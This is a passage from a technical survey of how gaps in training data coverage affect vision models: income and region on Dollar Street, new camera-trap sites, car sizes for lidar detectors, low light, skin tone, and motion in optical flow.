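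By Bayes' rule, P(factor | error) / P(factor) equals P(error | factor) / P(error). An error ratio of 1.7 therefore also means the model is wrong 2.7 times as often on images with the factor as on average. The table shows CLIP's highest ratios for several groups.

| Group of homes | Factors with the highest error ratios |
|---|---|
| Low income | Texture 1.7, occlusion 1.2, darker lighting 0.9 |
| Africa | Texture 1.6, occlusion 0.9, darker lighting 0.8 |
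| High income | Smaller object 2.8 |
| Europe | Smaller object 2.8, multiple objects 0.7 |
| The Americas | Smaller object 1.2, multiple objects 0.3 |

The sizes of these ratios are hard to compare between high-income and low-income homes. A model can't be wrong on more than 100% of the images with a factor, so the ratio can reach 9 in a group with a 10% error rate but only 1.5 in a group with a 40% error rate. Comparing which factors rank highest in each group is more useful. In high-income homes, CLIP's errors were associated mainly with small objects, which are difficult for most models. In low-income homes, they were associated mainly with unfamiliar materials and surfaces, blocked views and dim rooms.

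Results for single classes fit the two mechanisms described above. In photographs of sofas from Africa, texture had an error ratio of 7.2, which suggests that the sofas themselves looked different. Background was the factor most associated with errors for showers (1.2) and bathrooms (1.1) in Africa.

Of the three factors that stand out in low-income homes, texture is the most likely to reflect a coverage gap. A sofa with an unusual surface may be no harder to recognise than any other if the model has trained on similar ones. Occlusion and dim light remove information from the picture, so they would probably cause errors even if they were common in training.

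### Why balancing labels is not enough

Gustafson and colleagues found that a lack of training images in a class explained little of models' poor accuracy on these objects. They studied five models that had used ImageNet-21k, a public collection of about 14 million labelled images. The correlation between the number of training images in a class and accuracy on Dollar Street ranged from 0.10 to 0.22. Squaring these values shows that class size accounted for only about 1% to 5% of the variation in accuracy. Image resolution had almost no relationship with accuracy, with correlations below 0.05 in absolute value.

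Class size could not have explained much of the income gap in any case, because a sofa in a poor home and a sofa in a rich home belong to the same class. Balancing the number of images per label would not fill this coverage gap, just as it would not for the cyclists who appear only in daylight. The developer has to choose images within each label by what they show.

However, the study does not directly show a coverage gap, because the researchers did not count how many of ImageNet's sofas have each kind of texture. They found that certain factors and errors tend to occur together, which could have several causes.

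The way the researchers picked the reference images builds in some association between the factors and errors, especially if models share the same weaknesses. For most classes, the reference images were the three photographs that a standard network had classified correctly with the highest confidence. Annotators were therefore marking how each image differed from pictures that a model already classified well.

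Disputed labels are another possible cause. Annotators disagreed with the original label for 18.1% of the images. When the researchers showed these images to people in several countries, those from the region where the photograph was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and those from elsewhere 46.8%. The similar rates suggest that cultural differences between annotators were not the main reason for the disagreement. Because people rejected about half of these labels, around 9% of all the images may have questionable labels. Disagreement was especially common for toilet paper, showers and kitchen sinks, which were also among the classes with the largest accuracy gaps, so poor labels may account for part of those gaps.

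Region and income are also difficult to separate. The dataset has no images from low-income homes in Europe, while more than half of its African images come from low-income homes. An apparent effect of living in Africa may therefore be partly an effect of poverty, and vice versa.

Gustafson and colleagues also tested this association in a small experiment, comparing a standard network with one trained to rely less on texture. Both used the same set of about a million ImageNet images. Among images marked with texture, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 29.3% on low-income images and from 18.6% to 21.6% on African images. Overall accuracy rose from 32.2% to 33.0%. Changing the training can therefore recover a little of the loss without new photographs from poorer homes. Gustafson and colleagues do not report the change for high-income images marked with texture, so it is unclear how much the gap narrowed.

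### Recognising rooms

Income also affects how well models recognise whole scenes. In *Digital divides in scene recognition*, Greene, Josyula and colleagues (2024) tested six networks on about 1,200 Dollar Street photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms, none of which showed people. The networks had been trained on Places, a large collection of web images sorted by type of scene. Three of them had scored 53% to 55% on the standard Places test but scored only 21% to 33% on the Dollar Street rooms. Accuracy rose with family income and with a country's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

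Mistakes about a home can also be insulting. The researchers listed nine labels that would be offensive when applied to someone's home, including "slum", "jail cell" and "landfill". At least one of them was among a network's top five predictions for 27% of the images, and these labels were more common for poorer families.

The researchers also tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that answers questions about images. The table shows its accuracy on Dollar Street and on about 1,000 photographs from the rental site Airbnb.

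| Human development of the country | Dollar Street accuracy | Airbnb accuracy | Vague answers on Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43% | 79% | 37% |
| Medium | 56% | 80% | 34% |
| High | 79% | 81% | 15% |
| Very high | 91% | 82% | 5% |

The last column counts vague answers such as "room" or "dwelling". If the researchers treated all of them as wrong, these answers could account for up to 32 points of the 48-point gap between the top and bottom rows. GPT-4V may have given vague answers because its confidence was lower for poorer homes, or because OpenAI had trained it to avoid potentially offensive labels. If OpenAI had, the low accuracy would partly reflect a policy about wording.

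The Airbnb result suggests that the country itself was not the main difficulty. Hosts take these pictures to attract paying guests, so the rooms are probably tidier, brighter and more alike across countries than those on Dollar Street. The small upward trend in GPT-4V's accuracy was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out a gap of a few points, but a gap as large as Dollar Street's would have been obvious. The Dollar Street results also support this interpretation, because a country's development level no longer had a significant effect on GPT-4V's accuracy once the researchers controlled for family income.

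Accuracy can also vary within a rich country. On Airbnb photographs from the United States, GPT-4V's accuracy ranged from 80% in lower-income counties to 91% in higher-income ones. The older networks also did worse on Airbnb photographs from less developed countries, but GPT-4V did not.

### Familiar animals at unfamiliar sites

Homes differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the setting. Wildlife cameras make this easier. Biologists mount a camera in one place, and heat or movement triggers it, so no photographer chooses the subject or the angle, and the background hardly changes.

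Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest, keeping to one region so that the species would be the same everywhere. They trained a classifier on images from ten sites, then tested it on images from other days at those sites and on images from nine new sites. The overall mix of species was similar in both tests, so class imbalance is unlikely to explain the difference in results.

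| Input to the classifier | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The error more than doubled at new sites, whether or not the images were cropped. Cropping removes most of the background and halved the error, so the surroundings clearly matter, but it did not reduce the relative increase at new sites. The classifier may still have relied on the strip of background left around the animal, or on each site's lighting and usual viewing angle. Some cameras used infrared light and others a white flash, so a new site could also mean a new kind of image.

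Adding more images from the same training sites improved accuracy at new sites only slightly. The classifier was right on 80.6% of cropped images from new sites when trained on a quarter of the images from each training site, 83.0% when trained on half, and 83.4% when trained on all of them. Beery and colleagues also estimated that a species would need about 10,000 training examples to have the same error rate at new sites as it had at familiar sites with 500. This estimate is rough because it comes from lines fitted to widely scattered points.

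Adding more training sites, the obvious alternative, made little difference in this study. Performance at new sites stayed about the same as the number of training sites rose from two to ten. Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten but did not have the data to test this. A handful of extra sites may be too few to teach a model which parts of a scene it can ignore.

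Finding an animal was easier than identifying its species. A detector's mAP fell only from about 0.77 at familiar sites to 0.71 at new ones, and it was about 0.85 at both when the researchers used the most confident detection from each burst of frames. This suggests using a general detector to find animals anywhere and a classifier trained on a small set of labelled local images to identify them, as Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed a year later in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*. The local images are still necessary because a new region can have new species as well as new backgrounds. Researchers still use the 2018 dataset to test newer methods. *WildIng* (2026), for example, pairs it with photographs from the African savanna.

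### German detectors and American cars

Sometimes a model detects an unfamiliar object but gets its shape wrong. At the time of a 2020 study, the best-selling vehicle in the United States was the Ford F-Series, a truck more than 5 metres long, while Germany's was the Volkswagen Golf, at about 4 metres. A detector trained on German streets may therefore underestimate the size of American cars.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, examined this with detectors that use lidar, a laser scanner that records its surroundings as a 3D point cloud. The detectors draw a 3D box around each car. The researchers matched boxes by shared volume instead of shared area, and required an overlap of more than 70% instead of the common 50%.

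This rule is strict about size. If a box has the right centre and direction but is 15% too small in length, width and height, it covers 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 61% of the true volume and counts as a miss. Seen from above, where height does not matter, the same box covers 72% of the true area and passes.

A detector trained on KITTI, which was recorded around Karlsruhe, reached an AP of only 0.119 on fully visible cars within 30 metres in the Waymo Open Dataset from the United States. A detector trained on Waymo data reached 0.853. Besides the cars, the two datasets differed in many ways, including the scanners, the weather and the time of day.

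Two tests showed that car size was the main problem. The first used German streets as the test set. When the researchers lowered the required overlap between predicted and true boxes to below 40%, detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained in Germany, so they were finding the cars but placing inaccurate boxes around them. In the second test, the researchers corrected only the sizes of the German-trained detector's boxes on Waymo data. AP rose from 0.119 to 0.771, which closed 89% of the gap to the detector trained on Waymo data.

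The remedy, which Wang and colleagues call statistical normalisation, needs no labelled scenes from the new country:

1. Calculate the average length, width and height of cars in both places, and take the difference.
2. Add this difference to every labelled car box in the original training scenes.
3. Stretch or shrink the laser points inside each box to fit its new size.
4. Train the detector further on the altered scenes.

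The researchers took the American averages from the test dataset's labels for their main results, but a company could get them from vehicle registrations or sales figures. They compared this method with adding the size difference directly to the detector's predicted boxes, and with training the detector further on ten labelled scenes from the new place.

| Detector tested on American streets | AP in 3D | AP seen from above |
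|---|---|---|
| Trained in Germany, unchanged | 0.119 | 0.452 |
| Size difference added to each predicted box | 0.162 | 0.861 |
| Trained further on resized German cars | 0.533 | 0.846 |
| Trained further on ten labelled American scenes | 0.709 | 0.874 |
| Trained on American data from the start | 0.853 | 0.901 |

Adjusting the predictions did little to improve the 3D score, and on data from Miami and Pittsburgh it reduced AP from 0.277 to 0.090. The detector already draws somewhat larger boxes when the laser points show a larger car, so adding the full difference makes many boxes too big. Training on resized cars avoids this because the detector learns how box size relates to the points.

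Using ten labelled scenes gave even better results in 3D, so a very small amount of local data can help a lot when the model has already learned most of what it needs. This may not apply to the household objects on Dollar Street, which differ in material, shape and setting rather than in one measurement with a known average. The experiment also used laser points rather than photographs, but Wang and colleagues argue that cameras have a similar weakness, because they too capture a car from only one side and the model has to estimate the rest from what it learned in training.

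### Larger datasets and newer models

Newer image models still do worse on photographs from poorer homes. *DINOv2* (2023), which introduced a model that learns from unlabeled images, reports that the model's performance on Dollar Street was 25.7% lower for Africa than for Europe and differed by 31.7% between high and low incomes. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced the model's successor, reports a 23% drop from the highest incomes to low ones. It also reports a difference of over 14% between Europe and Africa, compared with over 17% for DINOv2. The two papers give different figures for DINOv2, so only the later paper's comparison fairly measures progress.

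Larger training sets seem to help. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion examples. The larger set brought statistically significant gains on tests of cultural diversity, but results on Western-oriented tests were quite different. The slice scaling law would predict this. If 0.01% of the images show a certain kind of kitchen, the larger set has 10 million of them instead of 1 million, even though their share is unchanged. Common kitchens gain images too, but the model may already recognise those well.

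Better models do not necessarily close the gap, however. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, tested 27 models trained on ImageNet, using 1,600 Dollar Street images. Their STAMP score predicts how well a model will cope with unfamiliar images, without needing any of those images. It compares how much a model's outputs differ between two pictures of the same class with how much they differ between pictures of different classes:

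STAMP = 1 − (average squared difference within a class) / (average squared difference between classes)

Models with higher scores were more accurate on Dollar Street (rank correlation 0.94), but they also tended to have a larger accuracy gap, in percentage points, between high-income and low-income homes (correlation 0.75). The relative gap did not change significantly. For example, a weaker model might score 50% on high-income homes and 40% on low-income ones, while a better model scores 75% and 60%. Both scores rise, and the low-income score is still a fifth lower, but the gap grows from 10 points to 15.

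With only 27 models, the correlation between the score and the relative gap (−0.38) was just short of the usual threshold for significance, so the gap may narrow slightly as scores rise. The images covered monthly incomes from $210 to $1,841, which leaves out the poorest homes in the collection. The models were ordinary image classifiers, so the study does not show how current multimodal models, which handle both images and text, would perform.

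The wording of a label can also affect the size of the gap. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) compares how well CLIP matches Dollar Street images with object names and with descriptions of what people use the objects for. Matches generally improved with income, as in earlier work, but results varied less across incomes when the researchers searched for images by function than when they searched by name. A description of something that keeps food cold fits both an electric refrigerator and a clay pot, whereas the word "refrigerator" mostly suggests the electric one. Searching by function addresses the labelling problem that DeVries and colleagues noticed, but it would not help a system that has to tell the two objects apart.

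Recent tests of multimodal models by country mostly measure skills other than object recognition. *TimeSpot* (2026) tests how well models identify the place and time of a photograph. Accuracy for a single Asian country could range from nearly zero to perfect depending on the model. The paper suggests that models do best on countries with plenty of training data and a uniform appearance, but accuracy figures alone cannot confirm this. *NormViz* (2026) tests 21 models on social norms in 16 countries and finds some countries harder than others for most models. A model could recognise every object in a picture and still not know the local custom, so low scores on *NormViz* are not evidence that objects are missing from the training data.

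Unequal performance across regions does not necessarily reflect a gap in data coverage. *Towards Reconstructing Geographically Diverse Architecture with 3D Foundation Models* (2026) tests three models that build a 3D shape of a building from images. Quality differed between regions, even among buildings of the same type, but it correlated only weakly with how much data each region had. Southeast Asia had little data but very good results, because 68% of its samples were simple church facades. If its buildings had been more complex, the same shortage of data might have looked like the cause of poor results.

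## Missing lighting conditions

Night images are rare in most training sets and hard to interpret, so a detector may fail after dark because it had too few examples, too little light, or both. *NightSteps* (2026), which introduces night-time videos for predicting whether a pedestrian is about to cross the road, reports that JAAD, an established dataset for this task, has three night clips out of 347, and that another, PIE, has none. Adding night clips would help only if enough is visible in them for a model to learn from.

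### What darkness does to an image

Photons that hit a pixel of a camera's sensor during an exposure release electrons, and the camera converts the number of electrons into a pixel value. *Making the Discrete Continuous*, by Pais, Faccio and colleagues, uses a simple model of this conversion:

pixel value = gain × electrons + black level + readout noise

The gain is how much each electron raises the pixel value. The black level is the value the camera records with no light, and readout noise is a small random error from the circuitry.

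Light also brings noise of its own. Photons arrive at random times, so two identical exposures of the same wall collect slightly different numbers of them. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, this shot noise has a standard deviation of √N. With readout noise of r electrons, the ratio of signal to noise is

N / √(N + r²)

In a darker scene the noise decreases, but the signal decreases faster. The table shows the result for a sensor with readout noise of three electrons, a value chosen for illustration.

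| Electrons per pixel | Shot noise | Total noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 31 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.9 |

Suppose a pedestrian's coat produces 1,000 electrons per pixel and the wall behind it 1,200. The difference of 200 is about six times the noise. With a hundredth of the light, the coat produces 10 electrons and the wall 12, and the difference of 2 is less than half the noise in a single pixel. A detector can reduce the noise by averaging pixels, and averaging 100 of them cuts it to a tenth. But a distant pedestrian may cover only a few dozen pixels, so distant people tend to be the first that a detector misses as light fades.

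Cameras compensate for darkness in ways that change the picture further. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. A higher gain multiplies both the signal and the shot noise, which makes the picture brighter but barely clearer. The camera's software then smooths the noise, sometimes along with fine detail, and adjusts the colours. Light from street lamps and twilight differs in colour from midday sun, and the adjustment rarely corrects for this fully, so a coat that looks red at noon may look brown at night.

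If the difference between a person's coat and the wall behind it is still smaller than the noise after averaging over every pixel the person covers, no training set can enable a model to distinguish them in that image. A colour cast, a grainy texture or low overall brightness can leave the person easy to make out but make the picture unlike anything in the training set. More training data can help in these cases. Changing the model or rescaling the pixel values can show which problem a detector has. Neither adds any light, so if the detector then finds the person, the original image already contained enough information.

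### A detector tested on darkened copies

Pais and colleagues tested a detector on AODRaw, a collection of raw photographs, which store the sensor's readings before the camera processes them. They first cut the real test images into smaller pieces, which contained 9,650 labelled people, and sorted the people into ten intervals by the average number of electrons per pixel inside the bounding box. The detector's mAP stayed between 0.28 and 0.35 in all ten, so the amount of light seemed to matter little. The mAP varied far more with box size, from 0.11 for the people with the smallest boxes to almost 0.6 for those with the largest.

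However, the real images are weak evidence about deep darkness. The researchers state that fewer than 100 people in them averaged under 100 electrons per pixel. That is hard to reconcile with their results table, where three of the ten intervals lie below 96 electrons and each has about 500 correct detections. Either way, the darkest interval runs from 3 to 34 electrons, which is too wide to show where detection starts to fail.

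The researchers therefore made their own dark images. They took images of 500 brightly lit people and copied each one at a series of lower light levels. Their software reduced the electron counts as if fewer photons had arrived, so that the noise matched what the sensor would have produced. The person, pose, size, background and label stayed the same. On these copies, mAP fell from about 0.30 at 1,000 electrons to 0.10 or less at around 10. Below 3.5 electrons, the detector found nobody with a confidence of at least 0.5.

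However, the copies kept the gain of the original bright photograph, which made them nearly black as well as noisy. A camera on automatic settings would have raised the gain. When Pais and colleagues repeated the test with the gain raised to compensate, mAP never fell to zero.

| Average electrons per pixel | mAP with the original gain | mAP with the gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 965 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
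| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 33 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Both columns use the same amount of light. A higher gain reduces rounding errors when the camera stores the values, but otherwise it only multiplies them. At 3 electrons per pixel, this multiplication brought the detector's score back to about two thirds of its level in good light. Unfamiliar pixel values, rather than lost information, therefore probably caused most of the collapse in the first test. The rest of the drop, from about 0.30 to 0.20, could come from lost information, a kind of noise that was rare in the training data, or both.

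Gain may also explain why the detector did so well on the real dark images, since the camera would normally have adjusted its settings when it took them. A team with a similar detector could find it cheaper to correct the camera's settings than to collect more night images.

To check that the copies were realistic, the researchers matched real people in low light with darkened copies of other people who had similar box sizes and light levels. The detector's mAP was 0.30 on the real people, 0.31 on these copies, and 0.33 on copies dimmed evenly with no noise adjustment, so simple dimming makes a test slightly too easy.

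When the researchers required boxes to overlap by 80%, the detector scored somewhat higher on the copies than on the real people (0.18 against 0.15). Pais and colleagues suggest that annotators may draw less accurate boxes in dark photographs, while the copies use boxes drawn on bright ones. If so, poor labelling explains some of the apparently poor detection at night.

### What darker training images can recover

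Adding night images to the training set tests a coverage gap more directly. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, using EuroCity Persons, a collection of street images from 12 European countries. They took two detectors trained on its daytime images, one built for pedestrians and one general-purpose, and trained them further on its night images. They then compared log-average miss rates on a separate set of real night images. This metric averages the miss rate over several permitted levels of false detections.

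The miss rate fell from 20% to 14% for the pedestrian detector and from 19% to 16% for the general one. All the images came from the same collection, so a change of camera or labelling rules is unlikely to explain the improvement. The detectors also received extra training, and the night images showed new scenes, either of which could have helped. But unfamiliar lighting was probably part of the problem, because artificial night versions of the daytime images, which added new lighting without new pedestrians, also lowered the miss rates, to 16% and 18%. Darkness does not explain all of the remaining 14% to 16%, because detectors miss some people by day too.

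*AegisBench*, a smaller study of search-and-rescue drones, found much larger failures. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) trained three detectors on clear daylight images and tested them on artificially darkened ones. At about 1/22 of the original light, none of the detectors found anyone in either of the two datasets. They darkened the images without raising the gain to compensate, so this test is closer to the harsher of the two by Pais and colleagues.

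The less dark images still contained much of the information. With a third of the light, one detector found 45% of the people in a set of wilderness photographs, while another found none of them. Training the detectors further on images with about a third or an eighth of the light raised recall at 1/22 of the light from zero to between 6% and 19%, although the training set included nothing that dark.

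The improvement did not carry over to real night images. In 300 of them, taken from drones, one of the detectors found 2 of 759 people before the extra training and 4 afterwards. These images showed cities rather than staged rescues, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani had no matching daytime images for comparison, so the change of scene may account for part of the failure. Still, a team that had tested its detector only on darkened copies would have greatly overestimated the benefit. A drone operator might not notice the problem, because the detectors mostly failed by drawing no box, which is also the correct result for an empty field.

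### Skin tone and low light

Detectors might miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often at night because darker skin can have less contrast with a dark background. Another possible cause is a shortage of darker-skinned people in the training images.

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) examined both explanations using BDD100K, an American driving dataset. The researchers and a group of paid online workers sorted pedestrians by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify how easily skin burns. Types 1 to 3 were grouped as lighter and types 4 to 6 as darker. The researchers left out people with bounding boxes smaller than 10,000 pixels because they were too hard to classify. The training images contained 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. The test images contained only 387 lighter-skinned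 and 100 darker-skinned people.

The researchers first tested eight detectors trained on COCO. When a box had to overlap the true one by 50%, average AP was 92.0% for lighter-skinned people and 91.4% for darker-skinned people. When it had to overlap by 75%, average AP was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. The 3.5-to-1 ratio cannot have caused this, because these detectors had not trained on BDD100K. The mix of skin tones in COCO is unknown.

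For a detector that did train on BDD100K, Wilson and colleagues compared day with night, again requiring 75% overlap.

| Time of day | AP, lighter skin | AP, darker skin | People in the test (lighter, darker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 63.9% | 58.4% | 297, 75 |
| Night | 41.7% | 53.2% | 69, 15 |

The gap appeared by day, so darkness cannot fully explain it. It reversed at night, but that result is very uncertain because it is based on 15 people. Even the full test set was too small for firm conclusions, since the researchers estimated that the AP for 100 people could be off by up to 17 percentage points.

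Wilson and colleagues also tested whether darker-skinned people had too little influence on training. Tripling the weight of their examples raised AP at 75% overlap from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. Because both groups gained, the gap narrowed by only about one point.

Li and colleagues' study of eight detectors found no significant skin-tone gap by day or at night, but its first version had reported a large one. That version, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), found that the detectors missed 38.58% of darker-skinned pedestrians and 31.05% of lighter-skinned ones. The gap was 7.14 percentage points by day and 9.68 at night. Nearly all of the gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which each missed 38.78% of darker-skinned people but only 8.08% and 10.76% of lighter-skinned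 people, respectively. For the other six, the gap was under 3.5 points and did not always favour the same group.

The large gaps for those two detectors are gone in the final version, published in 2024 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. YOLOX, for example, now has a miss rate below 6% for both groups at every level of contrast. Later papers still cite the first version's conclusion, so their readers may not learn that the numbers changed.

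Li and colleagues' final results fit those of Wilson and colleagues better than the two titles suggest. Both studies found hardly any difference under the 50% overlap rule. The studies are not independent, though, because Li and colleagues reused the skin-tone labels that Wilson and colleagues had made for 3,513 people in their training images.

The final version also sorted the images by contrast. The average miss rate rose from about 27% at the highest contrast level to about 44% at the lowest for both skin-tone groups. However, both studies included only people whose skin tone the annotators could judge. People who are barely visible at night would usually be left out, so a gap between the skin-tone groups could still exist among them.

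The gap between children and adults stayed between 18 and 21 percentage points at all three contrast levels. To check whether the small number of children in the test images had distorted this result, Li and colleagues removed up to 80% of the adults, and the gap remained. But this changed only the test images, so it does not show whether the detectors had trained on too few children.

### How the choice of images changes the result

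Differences between groups can also depend on which photographs researchers compare. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, tested the detector DETR on FACET, a collection of 32,000 images in which annotators labelled 50,000 people. Because lighting makes an exact skin tone hard to judge, the annotators could mark several neighbouring tones on the ten-point Monk Skin Tone scale. The researchers divided the images in several ways.

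| Images compared | Result |
|---|---|
| All images, at several levels of artificial darkness | Better for lighter skin at every level |
| 1,000 random images for each skin tone, artificially darkened | Higher recall for lighter skin, no clear difference in confidence |
| Images labelled as well lit | Better for lighter skin |
| Images labelled as dimly lit | No clear difference |
| Only images in which everyone has the same skin tone label, artificially darkened | Better for darker skin, except for confidence in correct detections |

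The gap was clear only in the well-lit photographs. This suggests that low contrast between dark skin and dark surroundings was not the main problem, since that should make the gap widest in dim light. The last row reverses the result for the full collection, even though the detector and labelling scale are the same. Removing images with a mixture of skin tones also changes how many people appear together and what kinds of scenes remain, so the comparison no longer isolates skin tone. Another weakness is that the researchers created the artificial darkness by multiplying the pixel values without adding noise.

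Pathiraja and colleagues also ran tests in the driving simulator CARLA, where they could keep the scene the same and change the pedestrian and the weather separately. Skin tone and gender made little difference in fog, but the detector did worse on children. However, the simulator offered few pedestrians, and the researchers used only one for each skin-tone group. Almost all the pedestrians wore clothes that left only their faces and hands showing.

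The largest difference in recall between body sizes was 9.45 points in clear air and 4.95 in the thickest fog. Thick fog made everyone harder to detect, so the narrower gap does not mean that children were safer. For pedestrians close to the vehicle, the detector's confidence was about the same for children and adults, which supports the explanation that children are harder to detect mainly because they appear small in the image.

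### Training a model to represent lighting

Developers often try to make a model ignore lighting by randomly changing the brightness and colour of its training images. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues, 2026) instead tries having the model represent the lighting explicitly. This approach was inspired by theories that human vision estimates the light in a scene and then compensates for it.

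Their method builds on contrastive learning, which trains a model to give matching images similar embeddings and other images different ones. It divides each embedding into two parts and uses a different kind of match for each:

1. For the content part, two images match if they show nearly the same view, even if the lighting differs.
2. For the lighting part, two images match if they have the same lighting, even if they show different scenes.

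The total loss is the content loss plus a weighted lighting loss, and a weight of 1 worked best. Content took up seven eighths of the embedding and lighting the remaining eighth. To make training images, the researchers rendered about 102,000 views of a simulated house, each under the default lighting and nine other realistic lighting conditions.

They then froze the network, trained a new last layer for each classification test, and compared the results with those of ordinary contrastive learning on the same images. For detection, they trained the network further. The dark photographs in the table come from ExDark, the low-light collection by Loh and Chan.

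| Test | Ordinary training | Lighting-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in ImageNet, accuracy | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| Objects in dark photographs, accuracy | 28.7% | 28.9% |
| Type of lighting in dark photographs, accuracy | 50.1% | 52.8% |
| Object detection in PASCAL VOC, AP | 48.6% | 48.9% |

The largest gain was in recognising the type of lighting, which is close to what the method trains the model to do. The gain for objects in dark photographs was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The content part of the embedding did better on its own, at 29.9%, so separating the lighting may help somewhat. But giving the lighting part half of the embedding reduced ImageNet accuracy to 19.4%, lower than with ordinary training.

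The method also needs realistic changes in lighting. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the simulated lighting with simple edits to brightness, contrast and colour, the gains shrank to 0.4 to 0.5 points, again within the variation between runs. Such edits do not move shadows or change reflections as a real lamp would. None of the tests compared the same objects in good and poor light, so the results do not show whether the method narrows the gap between day and night.

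## Missing kinds and speeds of motion

Lighting problems and motion problems tend to occur together, because cameras often use longer exposures at night. Suppose a cyclist moves through the crossing camera's picture at 300 pixels per second. At 30 frames per second, the cyclist moves 10 pixels from one frame to the next. An exposure of 1/60 of a second blurs the cyclist across 5 pixels within each frame, and an exposure of 1/30 of a second blurs them across 10.

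The camera may also move. When it pans, the whole picture shifts sideways, and when it is mounted on a car driving forward, everything ahead grows larger. People and animals change shape as they walk, turn or bend. A training set can lack any of these kinds of motion, or contain them only at certain speeds.

Blur removes detail from an image, but a large movement between two sharp frames does not, as long as the object stays in view. A model that fails on such a movement may have been trained on too few large movements, or its design may be unable to match points so far apart.

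### Optical flow and endpoint error

Optical flow is the movement of each pixel between two frames. Endpoint error is the straight-line distance, in pixels, between the predicted movement and the true one. If a pixel moves 10 pixels to the right but a model predicts 7 to the right and 4 down, the error is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If a second pixel stays still but the model predicts a movement of 1 pixel, its error is 1. The average endpoint error for the two pixels is 3.

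People cannot label the movement of every pixel in a real video by hand, so researchers usually train optical flow models, which estimate that movement, on generated images. One influential dataset, FlyingChairs, has about 22,000 pairs of images. Software pastes pictures of chairs onto photographs, then moves the chairs and the background by random amounts. The labels are exact because the software sets the movements. Researchers can also change the motion and keep everything else the same, so optical flow provides the clearest evidence on motion coverage.

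Two common test sets are Sintel, made from an animated film with many fast action scenes, and the real driving scenes of KITTI.

### Doubling and tripling the motion

In *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Learning Disparity and Optical Flow*, Mayer, Ilg and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when motion speeds in training differ from those in use. They started with FlyingChairs, whose movements are about as large as Sintel's, and made versions with movements two and three times as large. They trained a copy of FlowNet, an early neural network for optical flow, on each version. The table shows the average endpoint error.

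| Motion in training | Tested on original motion | Tested on doubled motion | Tested on tripled motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.17 | 11.25 | 21.84 |
| Doubled | 5.04 | 11.68 | 20.82 |
| Tripled | 5.91 | 12.73 | 21.70 |

Tripling the motion in training raised the error on the original motion by 42%. Larger movements had replaced many of the smaller ones, so the network trained on fewer examples of the movements in this test. Error on Sintel itself also rose, from 4.60 to 5.75.

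Training on doubled motion did not help with doubled motion, and all three networks did about equally badly on tripled motion. Mayer and colleagues conclude that training motion should match test motion, but their results support this only for the smaller movements.

Endpoint error is a distance in pixels, so it grows with the size of the movement. But when the network was trained and tested on tripled motion, its error rose from 4.17 to 21.70, well above the 12.5 or so that tripling alone would produce. Large movements were therefore harder for this network even when the training set had plenty of them, perhaps because more objects left the picture or passed behind one another.

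### Sideways movement, rotation and zoom

The kind of motion matters as well as its speed. Kwon, Kim and Oh (2023), in *The Devil in the Details*, trained a later network, RAFT, on generated image pairs. At first the objects and backgrounds only shifted position, and then the researchers added rotation and zoom.

| Motion in training | Error on Sintel | Error on KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 2.55 | 10.31 |
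| Shifts and rotation | 2.33 | 12.09 |
| Shifts, rotation and zoom | 1.98 | 7.17 |

Training with rotation improved accuracy on Sintel, where the camera and characters turn, but raised the error on KITTI, where little rotates. Training with zoom helped on both, especially KITTI, because the scene expands as the car drives forward. Mayer and colleagues found similar results with FlowNet five years earlier, so the result is not specific to one network.

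Kwon and colleagues also varied how often each speed appeared. In one version, objects were equally likely to move any distance from 0 to 150 pixels. In another, small movements were common and large ones increasingly rare, as in natural video. The first version had a higher error on both Sintel (3.39 against 2.55) and KITTI (14.11 against 10.31). When all speeds are equally common, many training examples show movements that hardly ever occur in natural video.

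### Very small movements

The original FlowNet did well on Sintel, a benchmark made from an animated action film, but could not reliably estimate small movements in ordinary video. This was unexpected, because small movements are easier than large ones for traditional methods. In *FlowNet 2.0* (2016), Ilg, Mayer and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the training set, FlyingChairs, with UCF101, a collection of real-world videos. They found that most movements in UCF101 were smaller than one pixel. FlyingChairs and Sintel both had too few movements this small, so FlowNet's good score on Sintel did not reveal the problem.

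The researchers made a dataset in the style of FlyingChairs, with very small movements and some plain backgrounds. They trained their improved network further on a mixture of this set and an older one with 3D scenes. The network became more accurate on small movements and remained as accurate on large ones.

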